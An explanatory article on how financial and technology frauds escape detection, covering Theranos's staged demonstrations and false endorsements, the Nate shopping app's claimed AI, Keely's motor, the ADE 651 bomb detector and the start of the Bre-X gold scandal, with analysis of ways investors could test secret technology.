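Hindenburg Research, one of the best-known firms publishing reports on suspected frauds, closed in January 2025. Its founder, Nate Anderson, said regulators had charged nearly 100 people at least partly because of its work. He said that no particular threat had made him stop, and that the work had taken over his life. His decision is therefore weak evidence that legal pressure is driving short sellers out, though lawsuits from their targets might be part of what makes the work so consuming.

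Disclosure rules could make manipulation harder, but they can also expose critics to retaliation. The European Union publishes the names of investors who have shorted at least 0.5 percent of a company's shares. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring large investors to report their short positions to it each month, but it would publish only the total for each company. In 2025 a federal appeals court told the SEC to reconsider the rule's economic effects, and that December the agency postponed compliance until January 2028.

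Neither system would reveal that a short seller plans to close her position an hour after publishing. In 2020 Mitts and other law professors asked the SEC to require short sellers who announce a position to say promptly when they no longer hold it. The SEC has not adopted such a rule, so prosecutors have relied on general laws against fraud.

### Frauds nobody could short

A short seller needs shares to borrow and sell. Theranos was a private company with no shares on any exchange, and Madoff's clients held accounts or stakes in feeder funds, which nobody could borrow. An investor who worked out that either was a fraud could avoid losing money but couldn't profit from exposing it.

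Shorting a listed company that did business with a fraudulent one is usually a poor substitute for shorting the fraudulent company itself. Theranos put its blood tests in Walgreens pharmacies, but Walgreens was so large that even a complete failure of the partnership would barely have moved its share price.

The firms that declined to invest with Madoff had already done much of the research a short seller would do. If his business had been publicly traded, they could have bet against it and published their analysis.

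## Theranos: staged demonstrations and false endorsements

Short sellers couldn't bet against Theranos, so its investors, customers and regulators had to check its claims. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, then her romantic partner, joined in 2009 and later became its president. They told investors that Theranos had built a small machine that could run any standard blood test on a few drops from a fingertip, more accurately than a conventional laboratory. They raised more than $800 million, and a 2014 funding round valued the company at $9 billion, according to BioPharma Dive.

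An investor needed to know both whether the results were accurate and whether Theranos's own machine had produced them, because anyone can get accurate results by buying a conventional blood analyzer.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the fraud convictions of Holmes and Balwani. According to its opinion, Theranos developed about 300 tests for small samples but only ever ran 12 of them on the Edison, its own device. It ran its other tests on machines it bought from other manufacturers, some of which it had modified. Holmes often showed investors a newer device, the minilab, but Theranos never used it on a patient.

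### Why a drop of blood is hard to test

A fingerstick sample at Theranos was usually no more than 150 microliters, about a tenth of the smallest ordinary sample from a vein. A laboratory can dilute a small sample to increase its volume, but it then has to multiply the result to compensate, which also multiplies any error. There may also be no blood left to repeat a test that goes wrong.

Red blood cells also burst more often in fingerstick samples than in samples from a vein, according to testimony from Adam Rosendorff, who directed Theranos's laboratory from April 2013 to November 2014. Their contents leak into the rest of the blood and interfere with many measurements. Red cells are full of potassium, for example, so a damaged sample can make a healthy patient's potassium look dangerously high.

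Some fingerstick tests work well. *High-sensitive detection and quantitation of thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH)* describes a test for one hormone that classed 82 of 102 people as normal, while a standard laboratory machine classed 81 as normal. But even a modest set of tests can need more blood than one fingerstick provides. In *Universal capillary screening for chronic autoimmune, metabolic and cardiovascular diseases*, a single fingerstick gave enough blood for all the planned measurements in only 47.1 percent of 1,535 people. Theranos claimed to run hundreds of tests on fingerstick blood in a single device.

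### Demonstrations

Theranos staged demonstrations of its blood-testing devices for important guests. Staff took a guest's blood and put the guest in a room with an Edison or a minilab running a "null protocol", which made the device appear to test the blood without analyzing anything. Staff secretly ran some of the samples on other companies' machines. In August 2013 Holmes gave Walgreens executives a misleading demonstration of this kind, according to the prosecution's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (San Francisco U.S. Attorney's Office, 2023).

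Watching the machine work, the most natural check, did not expose the trick. Sending a second sample to another laboratory would have been a more careful check, but the two results might well have matched, because both could have come from conventional machines. To test the device itself, a guest would have had to load the sample, stay with the machine until it finished, and make sure the result came from it.

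The managing partner of PFM, a healthcare investment fund, happened on a better way to check Theranos's claims when he had his own blood tested at a Walgreens. Staff drew it from a vein, which should have been unnecessary if the technology worked as Holmes described. He asked Holmes and Balwani about this, and PFM invested after they assured him that Theranos's device had still run the test. The SEC had made a similar mistake in 1992, when it relied on Madoff to supply his own trading records.

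### Endorsements

In April 2010 Holmes emailed Walgreens three reports with favorable conclusions about Theranos's technology. She said they came from the drug companies Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough "after their own technical validation." Theranos had written the reports, and Holmes admitted at trial that she had added the companies' logos herself. Prosecutors said she had also made the conclusions more favorable shortly before sending them.

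The drug companies had been unimpressed. Pfizer found one Theranos report "not believable," and a Pfizer representative testified that Theranos's answers to technical questions had been evasive. Schering-Plough found Holmes "cagey." But she was still sending out the reports in 2014. Daniel Mosley, a lawyer who invested that October, called the supposed Pfizer study the "most extensive evidence supplied" on whether the technology was reliable.

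Theranos made its own report look like independent confirmation by adding Pfizer's logo, which takes only a few minutes to copy. An investor could have exposed this by finding the right scientist at Pfizer and asking whether Pfizer had written the report. Auditors have to confirm a bank balance with the bank in a similar way, but no such rule applies to investors in private companies.

Holmes also falsely claimed that the US military was using Theranos's device on the battlefield and on medical evacuation helicopters. The military never used the device to treat soldiers. Theranos had sent a few devices to a military base in the United States for a preliminary evaluation, but the devices couldn't run the tests the military needed. Another had flown briefly on a non-medical helicopter in Africa.

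Half-truths like this are harder to catch than pure inventions. If an investor had asked the Pentagon whether it worked with Theranos, it could truthfully have said yes. She would have needed to ask whether any soldier had been treated using the device, and where. General James Mattis, who oversaw American operations in the Middle East until March 2013 and then joined Theranos's board, could probably have answered those questions.

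Holmes created another false endorsement through the press. She told a reporter for *Fortune* that Theranos did not buy analyzers from other companies. The magazine printed the claim in a June 2014 cover story, which she sent to investors. The article made the claim look like a journalist's finding, though it rested only on her word.

Theranos also deceived Walgreens, a large company whose decision to offer the tests in its pharmacies seemed to be the best endorsement of all. Theranos had promised that fewer than 10 percent of patients would need blood drawn from a vein, but the figure Walgreens recorded never fell below 40 percent. By August 2014 Walgreens had cut its target for 2015 from 500 stores to 200, yet Holmes kept giving investors projections based on 900. Investors could have asked for the share of patients who needed vein draws, which was a good measure of whether the technology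 worked.

### Revenue

Investors relied on the revenue figures that Holmes and Balwani gave them. The U.S. Attorney's Office compared some of their forecasts with the company's records:

| Year | Revenue forecast to Safeway in 2010 | Revenue forecast to investors in 2014 | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $223 million | | about $500,000 |
| 2012 | $464 million | | none |
| 2013 | $934 million | | none |
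| 2014 | | $140 million | $150,000 |
| 2015 | | nearly $1 billion | under $2 million |

(The last figure is the total income that Theranos reported to the tax authorities.)

Investors received the forecast for 2014 when that year was three-quarters over and Theranos had earned almost nothing, so it is hard to attribute to the excessive optimism common among start-ups. Holmes also falsely told PFM in December 2013 that Theranos had already earned more than $200 million from its work with the military and drug companies. The real total was about $10 million, including about $290,000 from the military. A month earlier, Balwani had warned her that the company was down to about $15 million in cash and was spending up to $2 million a week.

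An investor could have required audited accounts or bank statements before investing. Even the 2010 forecast would have been useful, because comparing it with the 2014 forecast would have shown that the billion-dollar year had moved from 2013 to 2015.

### The board and the investors

In 2014 Theranos's board included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, the former defense secretary William Perry, and several retired senators and military officers. The two physicians on the board were Bill Frist, a heart surgeon and former Senate majority leader, and William Foege, an epidemiologist who had run the Centers for Disease Control. None of the directors specialized in laboratory medicine or had built diagnostic devices. They had spent their careers judging policies and people, and Holmes was very persuasive.

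A director doesn't need to know how to run a blood test, because the board can hire someone who does. That person could have spent a week in the laboratory comparing the Edison's results with those from the machines beside it.

Many of the investors had no relevant expertise either, including the media owner Rupert Murdoch and RDV, the DeVos family's investment firm. PFM did specialize in healthcare, and it asked good questions. In January 2014 it sent Theranos two pages of them, hoping to leave "no ambiguity" about what the technology could do. Theranos answered that the technology had no limitations. More expertise might have helped PFM write better questions, but it would still have relied on Holmes and Balwani for the answers.

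Drug companies were best able to judge Theranos's technology, because they had the expertise and some direct experience of the company. Pfizer, Schering-Plough and Celgene had all lost interest, mostly by 2009, but had no particular reason to announce it. They walked away quietly, as several investment firms had with Madoff, and Theranos raised money from people who knew less.

Holmes also claimed that Johns Hopkins University had evaluated the device. Prosecutors said the university had never validated it and had relied on information from Theranos.

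### The employees and the reporter

Laboratory staff knew the most about the problems. Before the Walgreens launch in September 2013, Theranos had not validated any test for patient use on any version of its device. Several scientists felt they had to resign. Holmes told one of them that she had promised the customer a launch and didn't have much choice.

Erika Cheung joined the laboratory the next month, soon after finishing college. Each day, before testing patients' blood, she ran samples with known concentrations through the Edison. The machine failed the check if its result fell outside an acceptable range. Cheung testified that it failed about one check in four.

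Staff didn't use a machine on patients while it was failing its checks. But Cheung reasoned that if the whole system failed that often, switching to another Edison wouldn't solve the problem. This seems right, because with the common limit of two standard deviations from the expected value, a sound machine should fail only about 5 percent of checks by chance. When machines fail 25 percent of the time, a pass may be little more than chance.

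Tyler Shultz, another young employee and George Shultz's grandson, took similar concerns directly to Holmes. Rosendorff also raised concerns, and resigned in November 2014 because he felt pressured to vouch for results he didn't trust. Balwani's dermatologist, Sunil Dhawan, replaced him as laboratory director. The director is supposed to ensure that results are good enough for patient care, but Dhawan visited twice and worked a total of about ten hours that year.

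By spring 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reporter John Carreyrou was investigating Theranos. Holmes and Balwani tried to arrange for him to have a fingerstick test rather than a vein draw. By May they had identified Cheung, Shultz and Rosendorff as his likely sources, and Holmes threatened them with lawsuits. His article, published on October 15, 2015, revealed that Theranos was using the Edison for only a small part of its testing, roughly 10 percent according to BioPharma Dive.

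By then the true figure was zero, because Theranos had stopped using the Edison by July. Holmes nevertheless said on live television that every test the laboratory offered could run on its own device. Balwani texted her that he was worried about what she'd said.

### The federal inspection

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates clinical laboratories, inspected Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, in the autumn of 2015. The Ninth Circuit describes the inspection as unannounced, though Theranos called it "a scheduled survey." In a letter the following March, CMS (2016) described it as partly a "complaint survey," which means someone had reported the laboratory.

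On January 25, 2016, CMS told Theranos that its failings posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety." The Washington Post's *CMS* (2016) explained that this term applies when a laboratory's violations have caused serious harm or are likely to at any time, and that the laboratory must correct them immediately. The finding concerned hematology, the study of blood cells and clotting. Only 95 of more than 17,000 American laboratories had a deficiency in that category, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*. Theranos had kept running a clotting test, which doctors use to set doses of blood thinners, despite erratic quality checks. Entrepreneur reported that 81 patients received affected results over six months.

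This finding concerned how Theranos ran its laboratory, not whether the Edison worked. The inspectors' evidence on the Edison came from Theranos's own files. In October 2014, 29 percent of the Edison's quality checks fell outside the company's acceptable range, and in February 2015 one hormone test failed 87 percent of its checks, according to Managed Care's *Federal Report*. Holmes conceded at trial that the inspection had vindicated Cheung and Shultz.

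CMS rejected Theranos's first response, in which the company had cited exhibits that it hadn't included. For several deficiencies, Theranos had written that there was "not enough patient data available for meaningful analysis" but also that it expected no effect on patients. CMS wanted to know how it had reached the second conclusion. The company later told reporters, "We've made mistakes in the past" (Fortune, 2016).

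Kingshuk Das, a new laboratory director whom Holmes hired to deal with CMS, reviewed the records for 2014 and 2015. He found that the Edison had given women prostate results that should appear only in men. He told Holmes that the machines seemed not to have worked "from the very beginning." She blamed the way the laboratory had been run. Theranos then voided every patient result the Edison had produced. A competent reader could tell from the quality-control data alone that the device was unreliable.

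### Sending the same blood to several laboratories

American laboratories have to take part in proficiency testing, in which an approved organization sends identical samples to many laboratories and compares their measurements. To pass, a laboratory has to report accurate results, however tidy its records are.

Theranos weakened proficiency testing by choosing which machines analyzed the samples. Mark Pandori, another former laboratory director, testified that staff ran the proficiency samples on other companies' machines while using the Edison to test patients. When staff ran the same samples on both, he saw large differences in the results. The testing would have been much harder to evade if the samples had been disguised as patients' blood, because Theranos wouldn't have known which results the examiners would see.

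Theranos had trouble even with conventional machines. In one 2014 testing round, it measured troponin, a protein that helps doctors detect heart attacks, on a Siemens analyzer. Four of its five results were unacceptable when CMS compared them with those of all participants. CMS wrote that Theranos seemed to have calculated its own acceptable range from the wrong data.

In July 2015 a group of researchers, mostly at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York, tested Theranos by sending it real people. Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults*, compared it with Quest and LabCorp, the two largest American testing companies. They recruited 60 healthy adults in Phoenix. Each gave blood four times within six and a half hours: from a vein at the start and end, for Quest and LabCorp, and by fingerstick at two Theranos outlets in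 between. The researchers compared 22 common measurements:

| | Theranos | LabCorp | Quest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results outside the normal range | 12.2% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Missing results | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

Theranos's cholesterol results were also consistently low. A person with a total cholesterol of 200 at the other laboratories would have scored about 181 at Theranos, 9.3 percent lower. Quest and LabCorp differed from each other by less than 2 percent. Federal rules allow a total error of 10 percent for cholesterol, including random error, so Theranos's consistent error alone nearly reached the limit.

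These results are bad for Theranos but not disastrous, because many of its measurements agreed with those from Quest and LabCorp, which also disagreed with each other on some tests. Joel Dudley, one of the researchers, said most of the variation was within accepted medical ranges, but that inaccurate results would have led to wrong medical decisions in several cases, according to The Scientist's *Inaccurate Cholesterol Tests from Theranos*.

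The study almost certainly didn't test the Edison. The researchers didn't know which machines each laboratory used, and Theranos had stopped using the Edison by the time they collected the blood. They were probably measuring how well other companies' machines performed on fingerstick samples. A similar study in early 2014, using some of the 12 tests that Theranos was running on the Edison, would have been much more revealing. A fund investing tens of millions of dollars could easily have afforded the few dozen volunteers and trips to Walgreens it required.

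### The verdicts and Holmes's defense

Prosecutors charged Holmes and Balwani with wire fraud (fraud that uses electronic communications such as emails or bank transfers) and conspiracy to commit it. The court tried them separately after Holmes said Balwani had abused her. Her trial began in late 2021 and his in early 2022.

| Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy against investors (count 1) | Guilty | Guilty |
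| Conspiracy against patients (count 2) | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Fraud on three investors in late 2013 (counts 3–5) | Jury could not agree | Guilty |
| Fraud on three investors in 2014 (counts 6–8) | Guilty | Guilty |
| Fraud on patients (count 9) | Dismissed during trial | Guilty |
| Fraud on patients (counts 10–12) | Not guilty | Guilty |

The jury acquitted Holmes on the patient counts, but some patients did receive inaccurate results. One testified that Theranos had wrongly told her she had HIV, and another received results suggesting a miscarriage when her pregnancy was healthy. To convict Holmes on those counts, the jury had to find that she had meant to defraud patients. A separate jury convicted Balwani on the patient counts, possibly because he ran the laboratory side of the business and prosecutors could link him to the delivery of inaccurate results.

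Holmes testified in her own defense. She argued that she had reason to believe in the technology because a senior scientist had told her in 2010 that a newer device could run any test. She said Rosendorff's incompetence had kept her from learning about the laboratory's problems. Her lawyers also tried to use Balwani's earlier testimony to the SEC to show that he was responsible for the financial model, but the judge excluded the testimony.

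Holmes may well have believed that the device would work eventually, but she told investors that it was already testing patients, while the scientist's presentations described what it "will be" able to do. Employees had warned her about the Edison, and she received weekly updates on the company's finances. Faith in a future device also doesn't explain why she put Pfizer's logo on a report that Pfizer hadn't written.

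The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions, sentences and repayment order in February 2025. It issued an amended opinion on December 22, 2025, and refused to rehear the case. The appeals court agreed with the defendants that some former employees, including Das, had given expert opinions without following the usual procedure for expert witnesses. It ruled that this made no difference, because the witnesses were qualified and there was plenty of other evidence.

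Balwani then asked the Supreme Court to review his case. He argued that the Ninth Circuit had used the wrong standard when it rejected his claim that prosecutors let investors give false testimony, according to Law360's *Balwani Takes Theranos Conviction Challenge To Justices*. The Court declined, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*. Holmes is due to move to a halfway house in Texas on August 23, 2027, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house in August 2027* (2026).

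## Trade secrecy and refused inspection in technology fraud

At her trial, Holmes said she hadn't told people that Theranos ran blood tests on modified machines from other manufacturers because the modifications were a trade secret. The prosecutor had promised to return to this explanation but hardly did, according to techyes' *Elizabeth holmes theranos fraud trial cross examination* (2021). Dark Daily reported that her lawyers tried to show she had made many of her more questionable decisions to protect such secrets.

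A company that had worked out how to run tiny samples on a standard analyzer would have good reason to hide the method from competitors, but Holmes could have told investors that Theranos used other companies' machines without explaining how it had changed them. In the appeals court's opinion, *USA v. Holmes*, Judge Nguyen (2025) points out that Theranos also ran some patients' tests on machines it hadn't modified at all. The need for secrecy doesn't excuse Holmes for telling *Fortune* that Theranos bought no analyzers, though it might excuse her for declining to answer a question.

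### Why honest companies turn inspectors away

In American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. It could be a recipe, a manufacturing process or a piece of software. A patent gives stronger protection, because it stops other people from using an invention even if they come up with it themselves. But the inventor has to publish how the invention works, and the patent eventually expires. A trade secret can last forever, though the owner has no claim against a competitor who buys the product and works out the secret by taking it apart.

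An honest company has good reasons to refuse an inspection. It can't take back what a visitor has learned, and the visitor may later work for a competitor. If it shows outsiders around without making them sign confidentiality agreements, a court may decide that it didn't take reasonable measures to keep its technology secret, and that the technology no longer qualifies as a trade secret.

A company's refusal to allow an outside inspection is weak evidence of fraud when honest companies often refuse too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one start-up in 100 is lying about its technology, and that 95 percent of the liars and 60 percent of the honest start-ups refuse inspection. An investor who meets a refusal should raise her estimate of the chance of a lie only from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

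Now suppose she asks for evidence that the machine works, such as results for 50 blood samples that she has collected and numbered herself. That is mainly what she needs to know, and the results wouldn't reveal how the machine works, which is usually the secret. If only 5 percent of honest start-ups would refuse this request, a refusal raises the chance of a lie to about 16 percent. The company is still probably honest, but she has a much better reason to keep her money until it agrees to the test.

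### What Theranos refused

Kevin Hunter, a laboratory consultant working for Walgreens, asked to see Theranos's laboratory, but the company refused. He objected to going ahead without a visit and left the project before the devices reached any stores, according to Cheat Sheet's *The Dropout episode 4 real life facts Theranos 41 actual Walgreens stores*, which compares a television drama about Theranos with the real events. By late 2013, when the stores opened, a visitor who knew laboratories would have recognized other manufacturers' machines there, though a visit would not have shown how accurate the tests were.

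Walgreens could also have insisted on a better test by refusing to sign until Johns Hopkins University had validated the technology. In spring 2011 Holmes took a machine and thick binders of data to the university. A scientist there told her that his researchers needed the device in their own laboratory to verify it for Walgreens, and she agreed to provide one, according to KFF Health News' *Beginning days of Walgreens Theranos partnership in the spotlight*. The university never validated the technology. Walgreens' executives ignored doubts because they were afraid of losing the deal, according to BioSpace's *Walgreens’ Execs Ignored Doubts in Theranos’ Technology in Fear of Deal Crumbling*.

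Pfizer was less afraid of missing out. Its reviewer, Shane Weber, called Theranos's written answers "noninformative, tangential, deflective or evasive," according to the Mountain View Voice. He didn't know whether Theranos was hiding a good machine or a bad one, but Pfizer could decline to do business with the company without finding out.

Theranos used the law to keep former employees quiet about what they knew. Like most technology companies, it had its staff sign confidentiality agreements. In 2015 its lawyers sent Erika Cheung a letter accusing her of disclosing trade secrets and threatening to sue her. Tyler Shultz refused to sign the statements the lawyers wanted from him, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal fees.

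Much of what the Theranos employees had to report was that the company's blood analyzer, the Edison, kept failing its quality checks. A competitor couldn't use the failure rate to build a better analyzer, but a broad confidentiality agreement can cover that rate as well as the machine's design. An employee who wants to report the failures has to guess whether a court would take her side, and pay a lawyer in the meantime. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but not people who take it to a newspaper.

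### Stealth research

John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, criticized Theranos eight months before the *Wall Street Journal* did, using only a literature search. The company had appeared in the *Journal*, *Fortune*, *Forbes* and other publications. But when he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, on January 5, 2015, he found only two articles by Theranos employees, both unrelated to its technology. Ioannidis (2015) reported this in *Stealth research*, a term he used for research that companies keep out of the peer-reviewed literature. He argued that such research leaves outsiders unable to tell which evidence to trust.

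Theranos's lawyers asked John Ioannidis to retract his article questioning the company. According to Keown (2017), in *Meet the Professor Who Was the First to Question Theranos' Research*, they also suggested that he write an article with Holmes arguing that clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was the best possible evidence for a blood test. He declined both requests. In July 2015 the FDA cleared one Theranos test, for a herpes virus, but this provided no evidence about the company's hundreds of other tests. Later that year Eleftherios Diamandis, a clinical biochemist in Toronto, also questioned the company's claims that its tests were faster, cheaper and less painful, and complained that it was hard to judge a technology whose details were secret.

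To check whether Theranos was unusual, Ioannidis and two colleagues later counted the papers published by 47 health start-ups that had reached a value of $1 billion. The 18 that were still private had published 425 papers, of which 34 were highly cited, according to MedCity News' *Health unicorns’ valuations often outweigh their body of peer-reviewed research, study finds*. The 29 that had since been sold or listed had published 413, of which 47 were highly cited. Ten of the private companies and 12 of those sold or listed had no highly cited papers, MedTech Dive reported.

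If nearly half of the most valuable health start-ups have no influential research, its absence isn't a good test for fraud. Start-ups have ordinary reasons not to publish. *Voice is the New Blood*, a study of companies that diagnose illness from recordings of speech, notes that publishing takes time and money and doesn't seem to raise a company's valuation. The Stanford Daily reported that two venture capitalists objected to the 2019 study. One said the sample leaned toward digital companies, though a co-author replied that these made up less than a third. The other said papers were only a small part of what keeps biomedical companies rigorous.

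But secrecy doesn't explain the gap very well, because companies can publish how well a technology performs without revealing how to copy it. *Metabolic profiling*, a review of methods for measuring many small molecules in blood at once, found that companies own most of the leading methods and that many have made peer-reviewed papers part of their business strategy. Independent validation helps a company advertise, and competitors can't copy it. Ioannidis asked start-ups for very little, perhaps one well-documented paper showing they had something extraordinary.

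He also said peer review would have revealed Theranos's problems early. This seems too optimistic, since Theranos would have chosen which data to send the reviewers. Still, a paper would have committed the company to specific numbers that other laboratories could try to reproduce.

### Nate's secret success rate

Albert Saniger founded Nate, a New York shopping app, in 2018. A user buying sneakers from any online shop could press one button, and Nate would supposedly use AI to choose the size, fill in the address and pay. The SEC (2025) alleges that Saniger raised over $42 million by lying about the AI, and that contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, filled in the forms by hand.

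In early 2020, an investor asked Saniger how often a human needed to get involved. He replied that the automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time, and more than 99 percent on the most important sites. The SEC alleges that people were actually completing virtually every order. The investor put in $4 million that April and another $5.4 million the next year. In June 2021, as Nate was closing a $34 million funding round, an employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero."

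Nate had a dashboard that displayed this rate. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says that Saniger restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and sometimes justified this by calling the data a "trade secret." The SEC adds that he told the engineers working on automation not to report their progress to other staff, so most of the company didn't know the rate. Investors could have learned from it that there was no product, but as with the Edison's failure rate, it would have been little help to a competitor trying to build one.

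Investors also tried the app, and their purchases went through. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' orders promptly. The deception resembled Theranos's staged blood tests, but it continued after the demonstrations ended.

An investor could have avoided the special treatment by signing up with an email address that Saniger didn't know. This became easy in July 2020, when Nate released the app to the public, months before the larger funding round. Saniger had told one investor that an average order took 10 seconds. Typing in the details by hand would take much longer, so timing a few dozen anonymous orders would probably have revealed the manual work.

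The stopwatch test would have been less reliable by late 2021, because Nate had started using bots, simple programs that follow fixed steps on particular websites. Saniger claimed in his sales material that bots crash whenever a shop changes its design, so an investor could have checked for them by placing orders at shops that had just been redesigned.

In June 2022 an article in *The Information*, a technology publication, cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. The company failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023. Saniger pleaded not guilty to securities fraud and wire fraud in December 2025 and is free on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI* (2025). No jury has heard the evidence yet, and the judge scheduled a status conference for November 5, 2026. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First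 Real Test* calls it the first case over a company's AI claims to head toward trial instead of a settlement.

### Keely's motor and the ADE 651

John Keely of Philadelphia kept the workings of his motor secret for about 25 years. He began showing it to investors in the 1870s, and said it ran on a force he had discovered in the ether, which he released using a little water. He gave his demonstrations in his own workshop. In 1888 a judge jailed him for contempt after he refused to explain the motor to court-appointed experts, but a higher court soon freed him. Joseph Leidy, a distinguished anatomist, watched a demonstration around 1890 and became convinced that Keely controlled an unknown force, though an engineer or a stage magician would have been better qualified to judge.

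After Keely died in 1898, the son of his richest patron rented the building and had engineers and scientists search it. They found a steel sphere of about three tons in the basement and narrow tubes hidden under the floor, and concluded that he had used compressed air. Keely's supporters replied that the sphere was left over from old experiments, but that doesn't explain why he hid the tubes, and nobody managed to get his machines to run anywhere else.

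John Keely's investors could have exposed him decades earlier, without learning anything about the ether, by asking him to run his motor in a building they chose until it had done more work than any tank of compressed air on the premises could supply.

The British businessman James McCormick sold the ADE 651 to several governments as a handheld bomb detector. Iraq spent tens of millions of dollars on it, and its police used it at checkpoints in Baghdad. The device was a swiveling antenna on a plastic grip, with no battery. The user inserted a card that McCormick said he had programmed to respond to a particular substance. When researchers at Cambridge University opened a card for the BBC in 2010, they found only the sort of tag that shops use to prevent theft.

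The Iraqi general responsible for the detectors said he didn't care whether they worked by magic or science, as long as they detected bombs. That is a reasonable standard if someone then tests the detectors. He later went to prison over bribes connected to the purchases, which suggests he had a reason not to test them. In 2009, a guard and a driver for the *New York Times* carried two rifles and ammunition through nine checkpoints that used the device, and nobody found the weapons.

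Thailand ran a more careful test in 2010 on the GT200, a very similar detector that its forces had bought in large numbers. Testers hid explosives in one of four containers, and neither the operator nor anyone nearby knew which. The operators chose correctly in 4 of 20 attempts, when guessing would give 5 on average. Guessing would give 10 or more only about 1.4 percent of the time, so the test could easily have distinguished even a mediocre detector from chance. In 2013 a London jury convicted McCormick of fraud, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

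### How to test a machine without learning its secret

The Thai trial is the simplest kind of test that doesn't require a maker to reveal a trade secret. The tester chooses the samples, hides the answers and counts how many the machine gets right. Someone testing a blood-testing company could send it some blood samples twice under different numbers, to see whether the results agree, and send the rest to both the company and a good conventional laboratory.

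This test is nearly conclusive for a bomb detector, because the operator has no other way to find the explosives. It is much less conclusive for Theranos or Nate, because an existing machine or a person could secretly do the work. To rule this out, the tester also has to control the surroundings, for example by keeping the blood analyzer in a sealed room with no staff or network connection. This doesn't work for an app like Nate, which can't buy anything without the internet.

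An expert chosen by both the company and its investors could inspect such a product under a confidentiality agreement. She would not show the investors the code, and would report only the answer to an agreed question, such as what share of last month's orders the software completed without a person. Since the company could doctor its records, she should also trace orders she had placed anonymously and compare the order total with what the company paid its contractors. The agreement must leave her free to report an unfavorable answer.

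Inspection can also settle some questions much faster than a performance test. According to Quinn Emanuel, the SEC alleged that a component of a nerve-stimulation implant sold by the start-up Stimwave was a piece of plastic that did nothing. Testing whether such an implant relieves pain takes a clinical trial with a control group, but an engineer could cut one open in an afternoon. Inspection works only if the expert is competent and sees the real thing, so having Leidy sign a confidentiality agreement would not have helped.

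Unannounced visits are useful against staging. If the allegations against Nate are true, an unannounced visitor to its call center would have found hundreds of people placing orders that customers thought a machine was placing. Federal inspectors had a legal right to enter Theranos's laboratory, but investors have to get that right in their contracts before they invest. A visit shows only what is happening in one place on one day. It can reveal which machines the staff are using, but not whether the results are accurate.

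### What a strict rule would cost honest inventors

Investors could give claims no credit until someone independent has verified them, so that liars would gain nothing by refusing inspection. But an inventor trying to raise $200,000 could not afford a $100,000 trial, though a fund investing $50 million easily could. Investors who insist on verification may also lose good deals to others who don't, as Walgreens feared.

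Some secrets can't be usefully tested without being revealed. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until she has it, and by then she has no need to pay for it. A new recipe for steel may have this problem if the only convincing demonstration requires showing the ingredients.

The rule would do less harm if it applied only to claims about what a machine can already do. An inventor whose device doesn't work yet could still raise money by saying so and explaining why she expects it to work. Holmes and, according to prosecutors, Saniger were raising money for devices they hoped to finish, but told investors that the devices already worked.

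Treating refused inspection as a sign of fraud would have hurt the Wright brothers. They had a working airplane by 1905, but they were so worried about competitors copying it that they stopped flying for two and a half years and wouldn't show it to buyers who hadn't signed a contract. The Paris edition of the *New York Herald* asked whether they were "fliers or liars." The US War Department turned them down more than once, and competitors used the time to catch up.

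In February 1908 the Army finally agreed to pay the Wrights $25,000 for an airplane if it could carry two people at about 40 miles an hour in official trials. This gave the Wrights the signed contract they wanted without requiring the Army to take their claims on trust. Their airplane passed the trials in 1909, and the Army paid them $30,000, including a speed bonus.

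## Bre-X and Jan Hendrik Schön: experts who trusted supplied data

Bre-X Minerals and the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön both convinced specialists who knew how to check the reasoning but took the measurements on trust. The US Army could judge the Wrights' airplane by watching it fly, but an engineer estimating the size of a gold deposit or a physicist reviewing a paper usually works from someone else's measurements.

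In February 1997, Bre-X, a small exploration company in Calgary, said that its Busang site in Indonesian Borneo held 71 million ounces of gold worth more than $24 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Bre-X drops 83% as Indonesia halts development of gold site* (1997). Its executives suggested that the site could hold 200 million ounces. CIM MES's *The Bre X Story* (2021), an insider's presentation, puts the company's stock market value at $6 billion and lists J.P. Morgan among its advisers. Busang turned out to contain only traces of gold.

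### From drill cores to ounces

To find out how much gold a hillside contains, a company drills holes with a hollow bit that brings up a long cylinder of rock, called a core. Geologists divide the core into short lengths (2 meters at Busang) and send samples to a laboratory, which measures the grade, or grams of gold per tonne of rock. If neighboring holes both hit gold, engineers assume that much of the rock between them contains gold too. They estimate the tonnage of this rock and multiply it by the average grade to estimate the total amount of gold.

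Bre-X's last estimate was 889 million tonnes at 2.5 grams per tonne, according to The Northern Miner's *Falsification and misrepresentation taint Bre-X*. A troy ounce is 31.1 grams, so:

889 million × 2.5 ÷ 31.1 ≈ 71 million ounces

Experts can argue about the tonnage, which depends on how far apart the drill holes are and how geologists interpret them. The grade comes from laboratory tests of the bagged samples, so if someone has added gold to the bags, the reported grade will be wrong even if every later step is done correctly.

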